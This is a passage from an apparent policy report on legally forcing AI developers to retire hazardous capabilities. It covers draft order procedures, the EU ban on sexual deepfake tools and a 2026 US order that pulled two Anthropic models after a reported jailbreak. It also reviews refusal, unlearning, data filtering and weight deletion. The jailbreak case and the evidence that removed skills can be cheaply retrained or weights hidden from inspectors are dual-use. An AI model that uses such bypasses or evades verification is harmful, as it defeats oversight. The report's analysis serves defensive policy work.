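If a mistaken 90-day order would cost $200 million and a correct one would bring a net benefit of $1.8 billion, officials should issue the order if it is more than 10 per cent likely to be correct. If a mistaken final order would cost $3 billion and a correct one would do $3 billion more good than the best milder measure, they should issue it only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct.

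Under the lower standard, officials who act on a 10 per cent chance will be wrong in nine cases out of ten, which is tolerable only if the order is short and reversible. The statute should also let the agency issue the order itself, because American courts will not grant a preliminary injunction on a mere possibility of irreparable harm.

#### Notice

> A temporary order takes effect on delivery. It must state the finding, the test and as much of the evidence as security allows. Each recipient must confirm in writing within 24 hours what it has stopped. The agency must give 14 days' notice of a final order.

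Advance warning gives a developer time to prepare its customers, but it also gives someone time to publish or copy the weights. Under the draft, a temporary order takes effect without warning, so customers may lose a service overnight. The confirmation fills a gap that Perez found in the EU Act, which has companies notify one another about a dangerous system but does not require anyone to confirm that it has stopped running.

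#### Hearing

> If a recipient asks for a hearing, the agency must hold one within seven days of a temporary order and before making a final one. The official who decides must not have taken part in the original finding.

EU product-safety law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but lets regulators act first in an emergency. The draft does the same. Seven days is very little time to repeat a complicated test, so the assessor should hand over its methods and results with the order. If some evidence is secret, a lawyer with security clearance could challenge it for the company. This is fairer than allowing no challenge, but the company's own engineers still couldn't check the evidence.

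#### Time limit

> Recipients must block the capability within 24 hours. If they cannot, they must end all access to the model within 72 hours. They must then keep the weights offline and unaltered until any appeal has ended, unless the agency finds that the recipients cannot protect the weights from theft.

When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft in the air finish their flights. A company that stops an AI agent likewise has to cancel or complete the tasks under way. The 72 hours allow for this, but they also give an attacker who already has access a little more time.

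How recipients leave a system after stopping it also matters. In 2013 a parked oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people, after firefighters shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. Likewise, a model that is offline but poorly guarded is still dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act would preserve the weights, while the FTC's settlements required deletion. The draft, like the specimen roadmap, preserves them first, which keeps the evidence but means the weights could still be stolen.

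#### Exemptions

> Approved testers may use the capability for one year. If a recipient has to end all access to the model, operators of critical infrastructure may keep using its other functions for up to 30 days.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Every exemption leaves an account that somebody could steal or misuse, so the agency should list each exempt user by name. It should also ask the company in advance whether it can separate exempt users from everyone else. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

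#### Compensation

> The government pays nothing for sales lost under a valid order. If the agency or a court finds that a temporary order was unfounded, the treasury pays the recipient's documented losses up to a limit set by law.

Compensating developers for valid orders would reward them for waiting, for the same reasons that apply to incentives. Compensating them for mistaken orders is fair and makes it easier for a small company to survive. But if a borderline order had a 90 per cent chance of being mistaken and caused a $200 million loss, the expected payment would be $180 million. An agency with a budget like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's $15 million would never dare to use the power if it had to pay that itself. The draft therefore has the treasury pay and caps the amount, which leaves some companies without full compensation. Constitutional protections for property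 may require payments above the cap in some cases.

#### Appeal

> Any recipient may appeal to a court within 14 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it, and the court must decide within 30 days. If the court annuls the order, the agency may not make another on the same evidence.

The last sentence comes from an American dispute over oil drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his ruling covered only the first order.

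The draft would prevent this, but a court that wrongly annulled an order could leave a hazardous model in service until new evidence appeared. Every recipient should have an express right to appeal, to reduce the risk that a challenge ends without a ruling on the order itself, as the recent asbestos cases did. Thirty days is also a short time for judges to learn the subject, and they would probably need their own technical adviser.

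#### Expiry

> A temporary order ends after 90 days unless the agency replaces it with a final order or renews it once, with published reasons. A final order has no end date, but the agency must lift it if a scheduled review no longer supports the finding.

The order grounding the 737 MAX had no end date. The aircraft returned to service 20 months later, once the regulator had specified the repairs each one needed. An open-ended order works when officials already know that something is wrong and the manufacturer can fix it. A temporary AI order may rest on suspicion alone, so it needs an end date. But if the order expires before the assessor finishes, a dangerous model could return to use.

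A final order should not expire automatically, because the capability could then return whenever officials were too busy to renew the order. However, an outdated ban could then stay in place simply because nobody reviewed it. If the agency misses a review, developers should be able to ask a court to require one within 30 days. The ban would stay in force until the review is done.

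## Two AI cases: a ban reached in stages and an order made overnight

Governments have seldom forced anyone to give up an AI capability, but the EU and the US each did so in 2026. The EU banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, after years in which governments had relied mostly on pledges, app stores and payment companies. The US Commerce Department issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models out of service about a day after officials heard of a possible fault.

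### Pledges and commercial pressure against undressing tools

An undressing tool, or "nudify" app, turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic image of them naked or in a sexual act. The harm is severe for the victims and very common, though each image mainly harms one person, whereas a cyberattack or a biological weapon can harm many people at once. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, and describes a German study that linked fifty European parliamentarians to such content.

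One of the first retirements was voluntary. In June 2019 the anonymous developer of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude images from photographs of women, withdrew it within days of a press report that made it notorious. Buyers kept their copies, and modified versions soon circulated online.

In September 2024, at the request of the Biden White House, Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to test their models for this kind of abuse and, where appropriate, to remove nude images from their training data. The payment services Cash App and Square also pledged to curb payments to businesses that produced or published abusive images. The operators of undressing sites did not sign, and neither did xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. The pledges therefore applied mostly to companies that did not want to sell the capability.

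Pressure on the tools' operators and suppliers had more visible results. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites under existing law in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites were offline or blocked in California. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned image models built to imitate real people. The technology outlet 404 Media later reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. App stores tended to act when outsiders complained. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, counted 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple then said it had removed 28.

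These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether total use fell. They do suggest that cutting off access to app stores and payments makes the tools harder to find and less profitable, while the underlying models stay in circulation.

### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people into sexual or revealing images and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. One fake image showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

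X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026 it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Far fewer such images then appeared publicly, but when Reuters reporters tested the chatbot soon afterwards, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 prompts. The reporters had often told it the person did not consent. Rival chatbots refused similar requests, so xAI could evidently have prevented most of this with safeguards its competitors already had.

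Governments responded with powers they already held. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access after X promised safeguards. The British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations of X under their online-safety laws. These powers mainly covered what a platform spreads and gave officials less control over what a model can make.

### What the new laws prohibit

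In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including one made by AI, but did not ban the tools that make such images. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

British law made sharing a sexual deepfake without consent an offence in 2024 and creating one an offence in February 2026. The government had also announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw the tools used to make them.

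The EU banned the tools directly, by revising its AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not mention them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the member governments added a ban to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed a similar one. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the means to deal with the problem, and perhaps the determination. He therefore decided to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

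Legislators signed the law on 8 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without freely given consent. Nobody may sell such a system in the EU, put it into service there or use it. A second ban covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. That percentage is more than twice what the Commission can impose on a developer that ignores a request to withdraw a general-purpose model.

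The ban also covers general services that lack adequate protection against this use, so it can apply to a chatbot such as Grok as well as a specialised undressing app. But a provider can comply by adding safeguards. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) quotes an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority as stressing that the rules concern a system's purpose and use, and do not prohibit the technology. For a general image model, compliance is therefore closer to disabling a function than to removing the capability from the model's weights.

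### The first day of the EU ban, and what it leaves alone

The ban had little immediate effect. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU still reachable on the first day. A first-day count is weak evidence of the ban's long-term effect, but operators had had almost five months to prepare.

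Governments had not prepared either, which was part of the problem. The ban relies on national regulators as well as the Commission's AI Office. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing national regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none, and eleven countries had only temporary ones. Critics also doubt that every regulator has the legal powers it needs.

The Commission used a different law to press the intermediaries. On the first day it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This is sensible because app stores are often the main way people reach the tools. The commercial pressure of the earlier stages thus continues under the ban, now backed by the threat of a fine. Victims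 can also complain to a regulator or go to court themselves.

The ban deliberately excludes lawful nudity, and it does not count an edit as manipulation if the person is no more exposed than in the original. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies to images like the one of Busch, because a bikini covers the parts that the law protects. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

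Other gaps are practical, since regulators have little power over an anonymous site hosted abroad and can hardly detect someone running an open-weight image model at home. The person in the image must also be identifiable, which the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz thinks sets too high a bar for victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin wants anyone who makes or shares an image to have to prove that the person in it consented. That would help victims, but it would also require people to keep records of consent for lawful intimate images.

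Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make these images harder to create and to push large companies to improve their safeguards. The second effect seems more likely, because large companies have EU revenue to lose, while anonymous sites may have none that officials can find.

### Four days in June

The American order applied to a single, identifiable company, Anthropic. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work. A week before the release, President Trump had signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), that executive order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models.

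Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem on an unrelated call with White House officials, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

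On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it had shut out everyone by about 10 p.m.

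Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the Commerce Department let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on it, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

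### The government's reasons

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave as the formal reason a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was plausible. Anthropic had said for months that hacking skill at Mythos's level was too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing that skill.

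Officials believed that Amazon had found a way through those safeguards. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that they had checked the findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Other officials said the method opened up the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Explaining why Anthropic was treated differently from its rivals, one official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its defences first.

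The company's conduct was also part of the government's case for the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, presidential adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after chief executive Dario Amodei refused. Sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) say the government had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order. Officials felt that a company that warned so loudly about AI risk should have paused the model as soon as they raised a concern.

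Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, many of them abroad, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

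### The company's objections

Anthropic disputed both the finding and the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. It described the bypass as narrow, and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company said officials had approved the release.

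More broadly, the company argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such tricks, so it aimed to make them narrow or expensive and to catch misuse quickly. If one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, Anthropic argued, almost no company could release a new one. Its sources also denied that Amodei had refused to fix anything. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* reports that he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, so both sides could have been describing the conversation honestly.

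### What the bypass showed

The justification for the order depends largely on whether the bypass gave users anything they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic later published its own comparison with other models in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

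Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the comparison names the models, so others with the report could repeat it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government published no evidence in reply, so outsiders cannot check whether it knew of something worse.

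The comparison does not fully address the government's concern. A method that unlocks a minor skill might, with more work, unlock a dangerous one, and officials could not have ruled that out in an afternoon. That risk justified demanding fast testing, and perhaps a brief pause during it, but on the public evidence it did not justify a worldwide shutdown with no end date.

### An export law applied to a chatbot

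Export controls normally govern what companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for certain exports, effective immediately, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which is how an export order came to cover foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

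Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions behind the order. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

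The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote access to software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked this power.

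One argument for the government is that access to a model can leak some of the underlying technology, because a foreign company can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer could reconstruct its source code with enough work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. He considered the government's authority plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

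The order also went far beyond the risk it cited. The military intelligence rule names specific countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Four House members, two from each party, asked the department whether it had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly* thought the order was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

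An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had understandably complied at once, since the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An order with doubtful legal backing can therefore be fully effective as long as the company is afraid to challenge it.

### The terms of return

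Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing them and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

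Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, but in Anthropic's comparison Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws. The filter therefore probably did little to reduce the danger if Anthropic was right about the bypass. If the government was right, the filter closed one route to a dangerous skill that remained in the model's weights.

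The more useful changes were in procedure. Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and quick reports of serious bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft asks four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
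- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's method would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is correct. Officials would have needed that comparison on 12 June, before they decided. An outside body would still need to do the scoring.

### What the order cost users

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The companies most at risk were those whose software switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model. American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and most foreign partners lost it for longer. The order also threatened to keep some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model they had to fix. The letter of 26 June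 then exempted them for Mythos.

Some disruption continued after the models came back. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that Fable performed worse than before and refused basic questions in biology. Other developers' customers were affected too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on 26 June, and more widely in July. No one has published an estimate of the total cost, so it is impossible to say whether the order would have passed a cost-benefit test.

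The order may also have reduced trust in the United States abroad. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, noted European calls to develop AI locally so that an American order could not cut off European industry. If other countries act on such calls, a future American order will reach fewer of the models that matter.

### Critics on both sides

Opponents of regulation saw the order as proof of how officials use power over AI. In Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026), the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky says that any start-up building advanced models is now at the government's mercy. Danny Jenkins, who runs a security company, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals ignore export rules and that American developers would fall behind. He had used a weaker Claude model to build working ransomware in a demonstration. The demonstration supports his view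 that the order took little away from attackers, but it also suggests that the weaker models need attention.

People who favour regulation, including Anthropic, which has proposed a law of its own, objected to how the government used its power. Rozenshtein called on Congress to set standards and a defined process. Just Security noted speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses. The Defense Secretary's public delight at the order did not dispel that speculation. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

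Some observers also blamed Anthropic, telling Reuters that the company had brought this on itself by warning for years about the dangers of advanced models. Those warnings gave officials a reason to take the report seriously but did not establish whether it was right.

### Comparing the two cases

| | EU ban on sexual-image tools | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public, including an estimated 3 million images from one chatbot | Unpublished report by one company, which officials say they checked with the NSA |
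| Notice | Almost five months between signature and application | 90 minutes by telephone, then an order with immediate effect |
| Scope | Every provider and user in the EU, according to what the system makes | One developer, according to the user's nationality |
| Legal basis | A prohibition written for the purpose | Export controls |
| Review | Regulators, complaints and courts, with guidelines open for comment | None in the letter; private talks, questions from Congress and a lawsuit |
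| Result | Nine of the ten most popular sites still reachable on the first day | Both models offline within five hours, and both back by 1 July with a stronger filter on Fable |

The American order appears far more effective in the last row mostly because of its targets. Fable and Mythos ran on servers that one law-abiding company, Anthropic, could switch off, whereas the undressing tools belong to many operators, some of them anonymous and abroad. An overnight order would have done no better against those tools, and a European-style ban would probably have worked quickly against Anthropic.

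Haste explains several of the American order's faults. Officials did not give Anthropic the evidence in writing or, as far as the public record shows, run the same requests through rival models, which Anthropic did within days. The letter was poorly drafted, and it also applied "until further notice", as News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes it, without saying what would end the restrictions. Officials could have corrected all of this with a few more days. No irreversible step was imminent, so the order did not meet the test for skipping the earlier stages, and officials had time to wait. Someone might have used the bypass in the meantime, but a temporary block on Fable's cybersecurity functions would have reduced that risk.

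More time would not have fixed the faults that came from the export law. That law sorts people by nationality, so the order barred a German hospital's security team and left an American criminal free to use Fable. Anthropic could not check nationality, so the restriction on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone. The law also works through private letters to single companies, which suits a shipment of chips to a suspect buyer but leaves every other developer unable to see the rule. Mayer Brown notes that the department could instead publish a control that applies to all models above a stated technical threshold. A published control would have been fairer, but it would still have rested on the doubtful claim that access is an export.

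The suspicion of favouritism has a separate cause, because officials could single out a company they disliked even if they had plenty of time and a law written for AI.

The European ban has the opposite weakness. Legislators wrote it for its purpose, but they acted seven years after DeepNude and only once a mainstream chatbot had produced millions of images. They then gave operators months to comply without ensuring that every country had a regulator ready. A general law on hazardous capabilities, passed before the next emergency, could avoid both weaknesses. Had such a law been in force on 12 June, officials could have blocked Fable's cybersecurity functions for all users, foreign and American, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the bypass on other models.

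## Carrying out the retirement and checking that it lasts

Once an order is in force, engineers must carry it out and inspectors must confirm that they did. A developer can use several methods, listed here from weakest to strongest: train the model to refuse, close access to it, train the hazardous skill out of it, build a new model that never learns the skill, or destroy the weights. The weaker methods are quicker and usually preserve more of the model's useful skills, but they leave more of the hazardous skill for somebody to recover.

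### Refusing requests and closing access

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. They usually add filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Developers can often set up this block quickly, and they can lift it for vetted users. But the filters also wrongly stop some requests from other lawful users, as happened with routine coding after Claude Fable 5 returned. An inspector can test the block by posing as an ordinary customer.

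Refusals and filters leave the skill in the model's weights. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that simple tricks have defeated even leading developers' filters. A refusal therefore lasts only as long as the developer keeps finding and fixing these weaknesses. Filters give almost no protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can leave them out.

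Closing access to a model ends all outside use at once, including beneficial use. An inspector can easily confirm that the service is offline, but not that the company has stopped running the model internally. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A few employees could therefore use the model after access closes, on too few chips to attract attention. For as long as the weights exist, the inspector would need records of what the company's chips were doing.

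### Training the skill out

Unlearning scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous material but keeps its processing of ordinary material the same. It is much cheaper than training a new model, and the loss of other skills can be small. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the technique on knowledge related to biological weapons. Both sharply reduced the models' scores on that subject, with only minor effects on general knowledge.

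But the skill can return after further training. O'Brien and colleagues found that this happened even when the training was harmless and unrelated to biology, so a customer who adapts a model to its own business could undo the unlearning without knowing it. One explanation, which they quote from earlier research, is that retraining tends to put a thin wrapper around a skill without removing it.

An ordinary test would miss this because the model does answer badly at the time. The inspector has to try to bring the skill back and then test the model again, as the specimen roadmap requires at month 6. A developer that sells a customisation service should also have to repeat the test on customised versions.

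### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A developer can instead remove hazardous material from the text before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the stricter of two screening methods, they removed any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in the final stage.

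A more selective method, in which a second program reviewed the flagged documents, used less than 1 per cent of the total training computation. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills. The filtered models also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by unlearning could.

A filtered model could still use hazardous information that a user gave it, and none of the safeguards, alone or together, withstood every combination of methods the researchers tried. The tests measured factual recall, not the ability to make anything. On the original set of four-choice questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and an inspector should do the same.

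Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions but lost no noticeable ability in other subjects, including biology. In their tests, filtering was also ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

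Filtering looks less durable when judged against an attacker's budget. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on proteins instead of text, and left out the proteins of viruses. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. For other proteins the figure was 99 per cent. But further training restored the lost performance, and it cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

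Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. If unlearning is a tenth as durable, reversing it would cost less than $10. These figures leave out the expertise and data that an attacker would need, which may be the larger obstacle. The cost also rose with the size of the model, so it could become substantial for much larger ones. Still, nobody should rely on filtering alone when publishing a model's weights. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments or developers may also have to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some support to controlling the data, because their models did not become good at handling one family of viruses by learning about others.

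Filtering training data requires the developer to train a new model, so it suits the next model better than the one named in an order. It also seems to work better for removing knowledge than general skill. A developer can use a list of terms to find and exclude papers on dangerous viruses, but cannot leave ordinary code out of a coding model.

### Putting the skill in a removable part

A newer method would let a developer keep a skill for trusted users only. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model and steered what each one learned. When the model was trained on virology text, for example, every update changed the virology module, but only some changed the shared part of the model. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collected in the module, which the developer could switch off for most customers.

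They tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering and resisted further training much better than unlearning did. It also let one training run replace five. In a separate series of models with up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between removed and retained skills widened with model size.

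However, removal was only partial. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model with one topic's module switched off still handled that topic as well as an ordinary model that was 61 per cent of the way through its training. Filtering that topic's stories out of the training data did no better, at 65 per cent, presumably because the remaining stories taught the model much of what it needed. Roland and colleagues also tested only a limited attempt to restore the skills, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more.

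The method makes an order to retire a skill easier to carry out, because the developer can delete one module and keep the rest of the model in service. But the developer has to choose the modules before training starts, when nobody has tested the model. Governments could help by publishing early which skills they may later want removed.

### Why records cannot prove removal

Testing can miss a skill, so an inspector would also want proof that the developer carried out the removal. Most research on such proof stems from privacy law, which can require companies to erase a person's data from a model. The simplest evidence is a log of the training steps. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that a model's owner can falsify the log and still pass the check. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) says that outside tests of whether a language model learned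 from a particular text give only weak signals.

A zero-knowledge proof is stronger because it lets a developer show mathematically that it applied an agreed procedure to a particular model, without revealing the weights. But it does not prove everything an inspector needs to know. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which proposes a proof of this kind, does not cover secure erasure of the original model, so a copy may remain on the same device. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that there is also no mechanism to verify that the model the developer serves to users is the corrected one.

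An inspector can narrow the second gap by recording a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. On unannounced visits, the inspector can check whether the file on the company's servers has the same fingerprint. The inspector can also covertly send test questions to the company's public model from ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those of the tested model. A dishonest company could still run a second model elsewhere, but it would have to keep that secret from its own staff as well as from inspectors.

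### Destroying the weights

Deleting every copy of a model's weights is the strongest measure a developer can take. The developer also loses all of the model's useful skills, unless it can afford to train a replacement. If no copy survives, the hazardous capability stays retired until somebody builds another model that has it.

Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Even an honest developer cannot prove that it has no copy left. Training a large model spreads copies of its weights across many chips, and developers save intermediate versions as they go. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so an employee could carry them on a pocket-sized drive. Even if the developer kept tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer is better placed to do this than an outsider.

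Inspectors can still gather partial evidence:

- They can compare the developer's list of copies with records from cloud providers, backup services and outside testers.
- They can look for unexplained transfers large enough to contain the weights.
- They can watch staff wipe or destroy the listed drives.
- They can interview engineers separately, with legal protection for those who report a hidden copy and penalties for those who lie.
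- They can monitor the developer's chips afterwards, because a hidden copy is useful only if someone runs it.

The value of a search depends on how likely it is to find a copy if one exists. If p is the chance of a hidden copy before the search and d is the chance that the search would find it, then after a search that finds nothing,

chance of a hidden copy = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a copy remains, and a search would find an existing copy 70 per cent of the time. A clean search lowers that chance to 7 per cent, and a second, independent clean search lowers it to about 2 per cent. But two searches are seldom independent. For example, if the copy is at an engineer's home, every search of the company's servers will miss it.

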